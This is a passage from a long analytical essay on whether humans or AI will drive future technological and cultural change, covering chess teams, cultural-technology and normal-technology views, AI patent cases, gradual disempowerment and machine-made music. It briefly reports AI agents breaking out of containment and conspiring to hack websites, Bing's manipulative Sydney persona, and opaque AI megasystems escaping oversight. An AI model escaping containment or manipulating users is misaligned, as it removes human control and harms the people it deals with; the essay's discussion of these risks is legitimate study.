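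Last himself gives people a larger part than that. In a 2018 paper reprinted in *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020), he lays out three pathways: AI systems replace biocultural humans, humans transform themselves with technology, or both happen in a complex mixture. In his account, human observers drive the process. They imagine a better world, act on the idea, and so change the conditions in which the next ideal forms. He also complains that Kurzweil leaves people nothing to do but wait for the market to deliver utopia. He thinks connections between people are growing by themselves, while global institutions that could steer the result need deliberate decisions and show no sign of appearing. This is a serious difficulty for his theory, because without such institutions, people can each influence the network a little and still have no way to change its course.

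### Many agents and no single successor

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, doubt that there will be a single successor, human or otherwise. They replace Good's intelligence explosion with "intelligence expansion", which covers both sudden jumps and slow growth, and trace it back some 2.5 million years to the first toolmakers. They define an agent as anything with a degree of autonomy, intentionality and identity. Today's agents are mostly people with a little help from technology, but later ones might include cyborgs, companies, cities, and self-driving cars that get some human help.

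A loop between understanding the world and changing it drives their process. An agent with a better model of its surroundings can change them more effectively, and the changed surroundings then require a better model. Early farmers knew enough about plants to settle in one place. Settlement brought problems of storage, building, waste and trade among strangers, and solving them produced more knowledge, which allowed larger settlements. Veitas and Weinbaum think the loop now runs so fast that people's models lag behind the changes people cause. They cite financial markets as an example and warn that acting on unreliable models can be catastrophic.

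They propose diversity as the remedy. In the society they hope for, each agent has its own worldview, built from parts that it can swap and share with others. Agents form temporary coalitions, much as volunteers do in open-source software projects. They argue that interactions among agents shape a society far more than the characteristics of any one agent do, and conclude that those characteristics "do not matter".

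A network in which people produce most of the new ideas may have the same pattern of connections as one in which machines do, so the pattern alone is not enough to tell who drives change. Veitas and Weinbaum also assume abundance, meaning that agents no longer have to compete for what they need to survive. Without it, slower agents could lose out to faster ones, and the population of agents might become much less diverse. Veitas and Weinbaum hold that diversity also helps to create abundance, so that each supports the other. This is possible, but they present it only as plausible and have no measurements to support it.

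### An agent that was already mixed

These three pictures share an argument about the past. Most people cannot divide large numbers in their heads, and nobody can run a hospital or design an aircraft that way. People think with paper, and they rely on institutions for memory and division of labour. Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner uses it as other people use memory. If so, the agent has long combined human minds with tools and institutions, such as clay tablets and parliaments, and AI is one more addition.

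The argument shows that the agent has been a mixture, but it is weaker evidence about the future because the earlier additions differed in kind from AI. Books store and spread ideas but don't produce new ones. Institutions are a better precedent, since a court or a company can reach decisions that none of its members would have reached alone, but until recently humans supplied all the judgement inside them. AI systems can propose ideas and choose among them, so a composite that includes them could keep its name and its human members while nearly all the proposing and choosing moved to the machines.

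IAI's *The end of being human* compares "cognitive assemblages", its term for groupings of people and machines, with the symbiosis that the biologist Lynn Margulis described. Mitochondria, which supply animal cells with energy, descend from free-living organisms that other cells absorbed. The merger was very successful, but it left the partners unequal. A human mitochondrion keeps 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus holds the instructions for nearly all of the mitochondrion's proteins. It is unclear whether people and AI could merge in this sense. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* explains that the parts of a new biological individual share a reproductive fate, and suggests that something a lineage has produced itself can become such a part. People and AI systems don't yet share that fate, because companies can build a new model whether or not people have children.

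### When one partner is much faster

The main objection to a lasting partnership is that the human part hardly improves while the machine part does. Suppose that a person's implants begin with 1 per cent of the brain's capacity and double in capacity every year. After n years the brain's share of the total is

1 / (1 + 0.01·2ⁿ).

The human share of capacity drops below half in the seventh year and below a thousandth in the seventeenth. Kurzweil's forecast is more extreme. He expects the machine intelligence built around the time of the singularity to be about a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. But a part with little of the capacity can still have a large influence, as a rudder does on a ship. The objection therefore succeeds only if the human part also stops improving the result.

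Individual cases in which a person corrects a machine's mistake can't settle whether machines will keep needing people. Logan and Braga describe how software at three observatories nearly missed the first gravitational wave detected from two merging neutron stars. One detector registered it, but a glitch made the software overlook the signal in another detector's data, where the physicist Reed Essick found it. Logan and Braga conclude that AI alone will never entirely replace human intelligence, but a fault in one program is weak evidence for a claim about all future AI. Chess is more informative because people have played it alongside computers for almost three decades, while the computers kept getting stronger.

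Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, played a match against Veselin Topalov the next year in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he explains that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. He also describes a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the programs and comparing their suggestions, so people did contribute to these teams at that time, though not through chess talent.

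Human contributions are much harder to find now. The best chess programs are rated around 3,600 on lists that compare programs, while Magnus Carlsen's record for a human player is 2,882. The two scales don't match exactly, but under the rating formula a player who is D points weaker can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, which is less than 2 per cent for a gap of 700 points. A weaker partner could still help by spotting the program's rare mistakes. Suppose the person and the program choose different moves in 100 positions, and the program's choice is right in about 95 of them. A person who always defers to the program gets 95 right, while one who overrules it in a random half gets only about 50. To improve on the program, the person must be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it, which requires recognising its mistakes without being able to play as well as it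 does.

Such knowledge should show up in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Players still choose openings, decide which positions deserve more computing time and look for plans that the programs undervalue. Yet at the top level nearly all games end in draws. The human players may add nothing, or the programs may already play so well that there is almost nothing left to add, but in either case the partnership no longer has much to gain from its human member.

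*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams did better at creating content than at making decisions. The AI in these experiments is now several years old, and as AI becomes better than people at more tasks, this pattern implies that including a person will more often make the results worse.

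### Where the goals come from

Defenders of a shared agent can accept all of this and reply that people contribute something other than skill. A chess program finds the best move, but people invented the game, decided that checkmate wins it, and still prefer to watch other people play. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, developed a style of pushing the pawn at the edge of the board unusually far forward. Grandmasters studied its games and chose to adopt that style. By the direction test, people kept a large part of the main role in chess culture, even though they had long since lost that role in finding moves. Kurzweil makes a similar argument about machine intelligence in general, which he expects to reflect human values because it will develop within human society.

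Chess is a favourable example for this reply because its goal is fixed and anybody can check who won. Medicine, law and music have no such goal, and people work out what they want from them partly by seeing what is on offer. In a network of people and machines, the machines would help to form those wants. The philosopher Schneider (2024) argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain, and she lists manipulation of what people believe among the dangers. She also describes an "AI megasystem control problem", in which separate commercial AI services might organise themselves into larger systems that are opaque to everyone and that methods for aligning a single AI would not catch. Millions of people would be part of such a system, but nobody would have chosen its goals.

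People could keep the main role through their values, but only if they kept revising them and the machines kept responding. A composite that still pursued the aims of 2026 a century later would be following dead people's wishes, and its living members would have no say in it. Heylighen describes a network that nobody controls, so it is hard to say whose revisions the machines would respond to. The institutions that Last says are missing would have to give people a way to agree on a change of aim and put it into effect.

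## The view that AI remains a tool of human culture

Some researchers think that no new agent is forming, whether a machine or a mixture of machines and people. They compare today's AI with printing, markets and government offices, which changed human life enormously while people went on supplying the ideas and aims. On this view, AI may put people out of work or help others govern them badly, but people still drive technological and cultural change, as they did after the invention of the printing press.

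### Large models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues group large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. A baker who buys flour, for example, needs to know its price but not the drought or shipping costs behind it. Election results and national statistics similarly compress what millions of people want or do. Such summaries always lose information. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building.

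On this view, a large model is a summary of the text and images that people have made. It estimates which words tend to follow which, and users can rework this material in ways that a library catalogue doesn't allow, such as turning an ornate passage into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the model, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. People mistake the model for an agent because large systems are hard to think about, and they treat markets and states as characters for the same reason.

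According to Farrell and colleagues, people, unlike these technologies, can act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and invent new goals. If nobody innovated, there would be nothing worth imitating. The researchers think that larger AI models will not gain these abilities, because a system that generates likely text has no conception of truth or falsity.

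*AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, adds an argument about goals. Officials at the US War Production Board in the 1940s had to balance military needs against civilian ones, with no common scale for comparing them. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that such choices are political and that machine learning cannot optimise them. They are right that no machine could find the correct balance, because there isn't one. But people settle on a balance anyway, through bargaining, habit and rank, and if officials routinely accepted a model's proposals, the model would determine the balance instead.

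Parts of the 2025 account fit the models of that time better than today's. Developers now also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run or completing a proof, so some of the feedback comes from outside the human record. Farrell and colleagues expected models to do worst in situations that were new or rare in their training data. An unsolved mathematics problem is such a situation, but in September 2026 Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a weekly *Quanta* dispatch, that 10,000 autonomous AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI had resolved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

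A defender of the tool view can answer that people chose the problem and that the agents only recombined methods people had already developed. The first point is a good one, and by the direction test it counts in people's favour. The second is weaker, because human discovery may work in much the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes research that maps a field from its publications and uses the map to predict which discoveries independent scientists will make almost simultaneously. If human ideas depend so heavily on the surrounding culture, recombining that culture can't disqualify a machine as an inventor.

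James Evans, the last of these three, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. He and his new co-authors still call AI a cultural and social technology, but they also describe a generative model as "a new actor rewriting" the culture that it helps researchers to measure. A model can be both because, unlike a market price, which contains only the choices of buyers and sellers, it produces new texts that people and later models then learn from. Calling AI a cultural technology therefore leaves open whether it could become the main agent. Farrell and colleagues leave this open too, since they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day discover truths for itself as people do. They wrote in March 2025 that all such systems were still very far from this, a judgement that needs checking each year.

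### What one clever machine would lack

In Good's argument, machines take over invention because they are cleverer than any person. The philosopher Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, doubts that cleverness explains human success. He credits cumulative culture, and calls the belief that cleverness is responsible the "Martian model", after the story of an astronaut who survives on Mars by scientific ingenuity.

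His main example is King William Island in the Arctic, where two British ships under Sir John Franklin became stuck in the ice in 1846. The crews were well equipped, and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic expedition, but every man died in a place that the local Netsilik Inuit regarded as rich in resources. About fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived. The Inuit taught him many of the skills he needed. Their parkas trapped heat but let moisture escape, and their snow houses stayed above 10°C inside without the walls melting. Generations had improved these techniques little by little, and there may have been too many techniques for any one person to learn.

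Copying can also go wrong. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia watched Aboriginal people grind the seeds of the nardoo plant and copied them, but without first roasting the seed cases. The food satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

People seem to have evolved to rely on imitation. In an experiment that Levy describes, researchers used a rake with its tines down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. After watching this, chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, but children copied the inefficient method. Copying served the children badly here, but it generally lets them learn practices that work for reasons nobody around them can explain, such as food taboos that protect against toxins.

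A single very clever machine without culture might therefore end up in the position of Franklin's crew, although it could read everything that people have written. Levy replies that a record from one date is enough only if the world does not change, and that otherwise even a superintelligent machine would need the culture to keep developing. The nardoo case suggests another difficulty, which is that written accounts often omit what everyone who did the work already knew. A machine whose account left out the roasting would repeat the explorers' mistake, and thinking faster would not make the vitamin deficiency show any sooner.

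This is a good argument against a single brilliant AI working in isolation, but companies don't build AI that way. Today's models start from an enormous part of the human record, and their developers keep retraining and replacing them. AI agents also work in large groups and share their results. If later groups start from what earlier ones learned, machines could accumulate knowledge of their own. By the reasoning Levy draws from history, machines would then have the advantage, and people might be the ones who lacked the local techniques.

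Levy sees no obstacle in principle to a "cultural ratchet" among machines, but he thinks such a culture would need members who disagree. People tend to defend their own theories and look for faults in other people's, so a scientific community can find errors that its individual members would miss. Ten thousand copies of one model may all have the same blind spots, so they are probably worth far fewer than ten thousand independent critics. This matters less in mathematics, where a proof-checking program will reject a faulty step however alike the provers are, but history and public policy have no such program.

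Levy takes some comfort from the need for disagreement. Machines would have a reason to keep people flourishing as a source of different opinions, and people could adopt the machines' innovations, as rival human groups have often adopted one another's. He concedes that machines might learn to simulate this diversity instead. Even if they couldn't, they could consult people without letting them lead, just as companies consult customers without letting them run the business.

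### Invention and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case on how technologies spread. Their definition of "normal" includes electricity and the internet, so AI could transform society and still be normal. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, and directing and checking AI to become a larger part of human work.

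They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, training a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters. Adaptation comes later, as people change how they do things to suit the technology.

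A better model speeds up the first stage without necessarily speeding up the others. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. A speaker in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* (2026) makes a similar point against the singularity, arguing that even if each model writes the code for the next, armies, governments and companies will find it hard to put the models to use, so having the best one on a laboratory's server is not enough.

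In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than the models' abilities will. They accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

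The result on fluid flow fits this distinction, because a proof is easy to check compared with a research programme or a law. Whether the gap will last is less clear. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can acquire the full range of human abilities, and suggests that companies could help it do so by paying people to record themselves doing a job and adding the recordings to the next round of training. For many jobs this may work. A machine trained that way would owe its skill to human culture, as Farrell and colleagues would point out, but it would no longer need people to do the job. Machines could perhaps replace experts at their existing work by imitating them, but to take over invention they would also have to go beyond what the recordings show.

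In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but he doesn't think any achievement in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. He hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. He also warns his fellow researchers against simply accepting that AI will do much of their work "instead of setting clear boundaries". He therefore treats human control partly as a prediction and partly as something people should defend.

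His and Kapoor's proposals may make this view harder to defend. In medicine, they and Bommasani argue, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. They treat this as a problem to solve and ask, for instance, what prevents more testing by computer simulation. Faster testing could save many lives. But clinical trials also let people decide which of a machine's proposals to accept, using evidence that the machine did not produce. If simulations replaced trials, machines would be evaluating drugs that machines had designed. Some bottlenecks keep people in the main role, so anyone who removes one for good reasons may have to find another way for people to make these decisions.

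The general pattern of AI use in the United States fits the claim that diffusion is slow. More employees use AI at work occasionally than daily, and firms in the information sector are ahead of most others in using it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

Surveys of adoption count users and don't measure what AI does for them. A firm that uses AI to tidy its emails counts the same as one whose AI agents design and run experiments. A small part of the population has always produced most new technology, so machines could take the main role in laboratories while most employees still didn't use AI every day. Adoption figures are more informative about customs and styles, which depend on people taking them up. Even there, slow adoption doesn't prove that humans lead, because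 people might slowly adopt ideas that came from machines. Figures on how often people reject or substantially change what AI proposes would be better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control.

### Who the law calls the inventor

A patent application has to name an inventor, so patent offices can't leave open the question of who invented something. From 2018, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed applications in several countries for a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor and said that no person had conceived either device.

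Nearly every authority refused to recognize Thaler's AI system, DABUS, as an inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", meaning a human being. The UK Supreme Court also required a human inventor in 2023, and held that owning the machine gave Thaler no right to a patent on what it produced. The European Patent Office also refused. An Australian judge accepted DABUS in 2021, but five judges reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent, though its patent office does not examine whether an invention is new. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

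The US Patent and Trademark Office's "Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions", issued in November 2025, treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software. It replaced guidance from 2024 that had borrowed the test for joint inventors and asked whether a person had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI. The office dropped that test for a person working alone with AI, reasoning that a machine can't be a joint inventor. The applicant must still have conceived the invention, which means having formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

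Patent law thus supports the view that AI is a tool, but it does so by defining an inventor as a person. The American and British courts interpreted statutes and did not investigate whether DABUS had thought of the container. If a machine forms the complete idea and no person does, under American law the invention has no inventor and nobody can patent it. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to overstate their own part. The rule also makes patent records useless for detecting whether invention has passed from people to machines, since the records would list only human inventors even if machines did nearly all the inventing. Property law gives the tool view better support. People and companies own the machines and can decide whether to build what a machine has designed, so they can keep control of an invention they did not think of.

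### The singularity as a religious story

Some critics see the singularity as a religious story told in technical terms. Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity: The Cybercultural Myth of the Human Future*, finds the motifs of a myth in it: a prophecy, a crisis of identity as people lose their special position, a transformation, and salvation. He draws on the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci, who found that writing about using technology to transcend the human body shares several themes with the biblical books of Daniel and Revelation, including alienation, a promised new world and the desire for immortality. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a political version of this criticism, arguing that the "prophets" of the technology industry present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

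Farrell and Shalizi trace the current debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, and say that from their perspective the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. That makes sense if "singularity" means an upheaval in how people live, but not if it means a change in who drives technology and culture, because humans produced and steered the Industrial Revolution.

The mythic reading fits Kurzweil, who expects people to overcome death and intelligence to fill the universe. It fits a simple handover from humans to AI much less well, since that would not involve salvation. A prediction can also resemble a myth and still be true. A full-scale nuclear war would look much like the end of the world in Revelation, yet the weapons that could cause it exist. The resemblance may help explain why people would believe in the singularity on thin evidence, which is a good reason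 to examine the evidence carefully. Mareš himself calls Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years "remarkably prescient".

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that nobody can dismiss the expectation of imminent superintelligence as charlatanism, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Their opinion is some evidence, though experts can share a myth too. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, has a stronger reply. He recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics like himself named the signs that would change their minds: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that sceptics respond by asking for another sign.

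Unlike most prophecies, a forecast can be proved wrong if its signs are specified in advance. The mathematical results mainly show AI's skill rather than who sets the direction, because people had chosen the problems long before. The break-outs are also relevant to who sets the direction because, unlike printing presses or markets, the agents took routes that nobody had asked them to take.

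## The view that human influence will drain away gradually

People could also lose the main role in techno-cultural change without any AI agent breaking out or disobeying an instruction. Companies, governments and individuals might hand over one task after another because a machine does each one better or more cheaply. Each step would make sense to those who took it, and many would bring real benefits. After some decades, very little might still depend on human decisions. This handover would not require an intelligence explosion, and historians could disagree about when it happened.

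A simple calculation shows how this might look to those living through it. Suppose that people direct 95 per cent of a country's spending and AI systems direct the other 5 per cent, for example by choosing suppliers and investments for companies. The human-directed part then grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI-directed part by 20 per cent. After n years the human share is

0.95·1.02ⁿ / (0.95·1.02ⁿ + 0.05·1.2ⁿ).

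The human share of spending falls below half in the nineteenth year, when people are spending about 43 per cent more than at the start. After 30 years they are spending 81 per cent more but directing only 13 per cent of the total. People as a whole get richer every year, and no unusual event marks the nineteenth. Real growth rates would not stay constant for so long, and spending is only one kind of influence, but a loss of this kind would be easy to miss.

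### Why the economy, culture and the state have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this view in detail. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people influence them through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. The paper argues that these systems' dependence on people to function matters more, and that people overlook this dependence because it has never been absent.

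In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People earn money by being useful to producers and spend it on what they want, so producers make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left workers free to move to others. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave workers with few other tasks to move to, and as wages fell, people would have less power to shape production by buying things.

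Culture has depended on people in a different way, because customs and beliefs have spread only through them. An ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually have no one left to spread it. This has never prevented harmful ideas from spreading, but it has limited the harm. That limit might disappear if AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. But people did most of the spreading, because Sydney fascinated them, so the case isn't evidence that a machine's ideas can spread without human help.

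States have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped to bring about public schooling and wider voting rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. The best evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources. They depend less on taxing their citizens, so they often have less need to listen to them. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Existing institutions may therefore outlast the need that helped to create them, though nobody knows for how long.

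The pressure to replace people would come mainly from competition. A company that insists on human review of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Expectations add to the pressure, because if students think machines will soon do a job, fewer train for it, and employers have more reason to automate it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure land, energy or other necessities. Relative disempowerment would be enough for humans to lose the main role in driving technology and culture. The researchers compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and have wider contacts than before but remain marginal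 in the countries around them.

A few people might also gain the influence that most people lose. If the owners of AI companies directed everything their machines did, most of humanity would be powerless, but human minds would still be the main drivers of technology and culture. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could keep this control, because the machines' work would be too fast and complex for them to oversee. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy held most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were rivals with their own aims, unlike machines that reliably followed their owners' instructions.

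### One example through all three systems

One objection is that the three systems can correct one another. If AI destroys wages, for instance, the state can tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the burden onto the state.

In this country, taxes on wages fund half of the government's budget. AI systems gradually take over accounting, design, teaching and most office work, and wages fall. Voters elect a government that taxes AI companies and pays every adult an income. Nobody goes hungry, and most people have more free time.

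A general strike could once have cut off much of the government's revenue, because the government needed its citizens' work. Now the citizens rely on the government for money, and a strike by people without jobs would barely reduce that revenue. Most of it comes from the AI companies, which can threaten to move abroad.

People spend much of their new free time with news feeds, entertainment and AI companions that the same companies run. When a party proposes raising the tax, the companies can try to turn the public against the increase, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing smoking laws and attitudes to smoking. The government could restrict what AI systems tell people about politics, but that would give it more power over the opinions of the voters who are supposed to control it.

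In this scenario, every adult keeps the vote, and the weakest point is the assumption that votes lose their force when people lose their economic leverage. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work and live largely on public money, yet politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners are safe because officials, judges and police officers are humans who respect elections and have parents themselves. If that is right, automating government offices and security forces is the most dangerous step, and the loss of wages matters less than the argument suggests.

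### Machine culture

Machines already take part in cultural change. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define the term as culture that machines generate or mediate. They analyse it through variation, transmission and selection, the three processes that researchers of cultural evolution borrow from biology.

Variation is the existence of different practices, ideas or works in a population. Machines add to it when they produce something new. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but they improved suddenly after AlphaGo appeared. This came partly from players copying the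 program and partly from its ideas leading them to invent moves that neither it nor earlier players had made.

Transmission is the passing of information from one individual to another through observation, teaching or other social learning. Chatbots now take part in it by explaining, summarising and rewriting much of what people read. According to estimates collected in *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and by late that year they had helped to write up to 24 per cent of the text of corporate press releases. One study also found that words typical of these models had become more common in unscripted speech. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that a person or an institution has to accept a machine's wording before it can last. However, accepting a suggested sentence takes one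 click and very little thought.

Selection is the process by which some practices become more common than others because more people adopt them. Recommender systems influence it by choosing which films, posts and people their users see, often to keep them on the platform. Writers and musicians then adjust their work to what these systems promote. People also select among machines, such as when they rate a chatbot's answers during training. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture. Someone who picks one of ten songs that one machine composed and another ranked is still choosing, but people had little to do with which songs were on offer.

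*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents progressively take over how communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to what people want, and people can no longer tell that this has happened. Sahoo thinks losing influence over culture is more dangerous than losing it over the economy or the state, because the loss itself would keep people from noticing it. People notice when they can't find work, but culture shapes what they want, so if machines changed the culture, people might want different things and not feel that anything was missing.

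The definition combines three conditions that don't always occur together. If machines produced and selected nearly all culture but served people very well, in full view of everyone, that would be a handover but not memetic capture. The condition that people can't recognise their loss also makes the idea hard to test by asking them, since their contentment would be consistent with either answer. Sahoo therefore proposes an index based on other evidence, a weighted average of four scores: how much widely consumed culture people make, how many decisions about distribution they make, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. The result would depend heavily on the weights, which Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to help set.

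### Whether a machine's discovery lasts in human hands

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would keep a machine-discovered strategy after the machine was gone. The experiment involved 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three players in the first generation were machines. The other 15 had only people.

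Players made ten moves through a network whose links gained or lost them points. A cautious player who always took the best immediate reward could collect at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early on to reach seven rewards of 400, for a total of 2,650. People dislike losses, so the researchers expected them to miss this strategy. The machines practised on 1,000 networks, while the people in the first generation practised on six. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves before trying alone. Players knew that some of the earlier players might be machines, but not which ones.

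In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people were still using the winning strategy in the last generation. In the other 6, it spread to people at first and then died out. Only 1 of the 15 all-human populations found it, and only one person among 600 discovered it. In the populations with machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine, and every player in the last generation had learned through a chain that led back to a machine.

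The machines supplied the important idea in these small cultures, but people chose whom to copy, and 86.7 per cent of them chose the highest scorer on offer. In each generation that learned from others, between about 30 and 50 per cent of the players in these populations could also explain in writing why accepting losses led to higher scores. These players understood the strategy and no longer needed the machines, so this looks more like learning from a good teacher than like losing influence.

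The result also depended on favourable conditions. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, a machine's strategy has to be hard for people to find, easy enough for them to learn and visibly better than the alternatives. In their simulations, strategies did not last if they were difficult to pass on or if their advantage was hard to see. In an earlier experiment by the same group, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people copied a better strategy from an AI but later learners did not adopt it. Laws, customs and works of art have no score that everyone can see, so the experiment is weak evidence of how machine-made versions of them would fare. When people can't learn what a machine has found, they may depend on the machine instead. Biologists, for example, use the protein structures that the program AlphaFold predicts without having learned to predict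 them as well as it does.

### The evidence from music

Producing a large share of new music may give AI little influence if few people listen to it. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of what its users stream. Even that overstates real listening, because up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fake plays generated to collect royalties. If 85 per cent were still fake, genuine plays of AI music would make up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

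On the busiest days, machines now make more new recordings than people do, which puts them ahead by the labour test. But machine-made music still gets very little of the listening, so people are still doing the selecting. This comparison is slightly skewed against machine-made music, because streams also go to decades of older music and most new songs by people find few listeners too. The gap is too wide for these factors to explain all of it.

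Deezer also causes part of the gap. It detects AI tracks and excludes them from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and by August 2026 it had removed more than 42 million of them from these. If it recommended them like other tracks, their share would probably be higher. Listeners are unlikely to reject them by ear. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, with two AI songs and one by human musicians, 97 per cent of listeners couldn't tell the difference. Human selection here depends heavily on a company's decision, which a detection program carries out.

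Listeners also know less about their own choices than they think. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74 per cent of streaming users believed they had none. These are different groups of people, and one track in a large collection is not much, but the figures give some support to Sahoo's worry that a change in culture can go unnoticed. The same survey counts against the rest of Sahoo's worry, since 80 per cent of respondents wanted labels on AI music and 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer has promised such a filter before the end of the year.

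### Would people push back?

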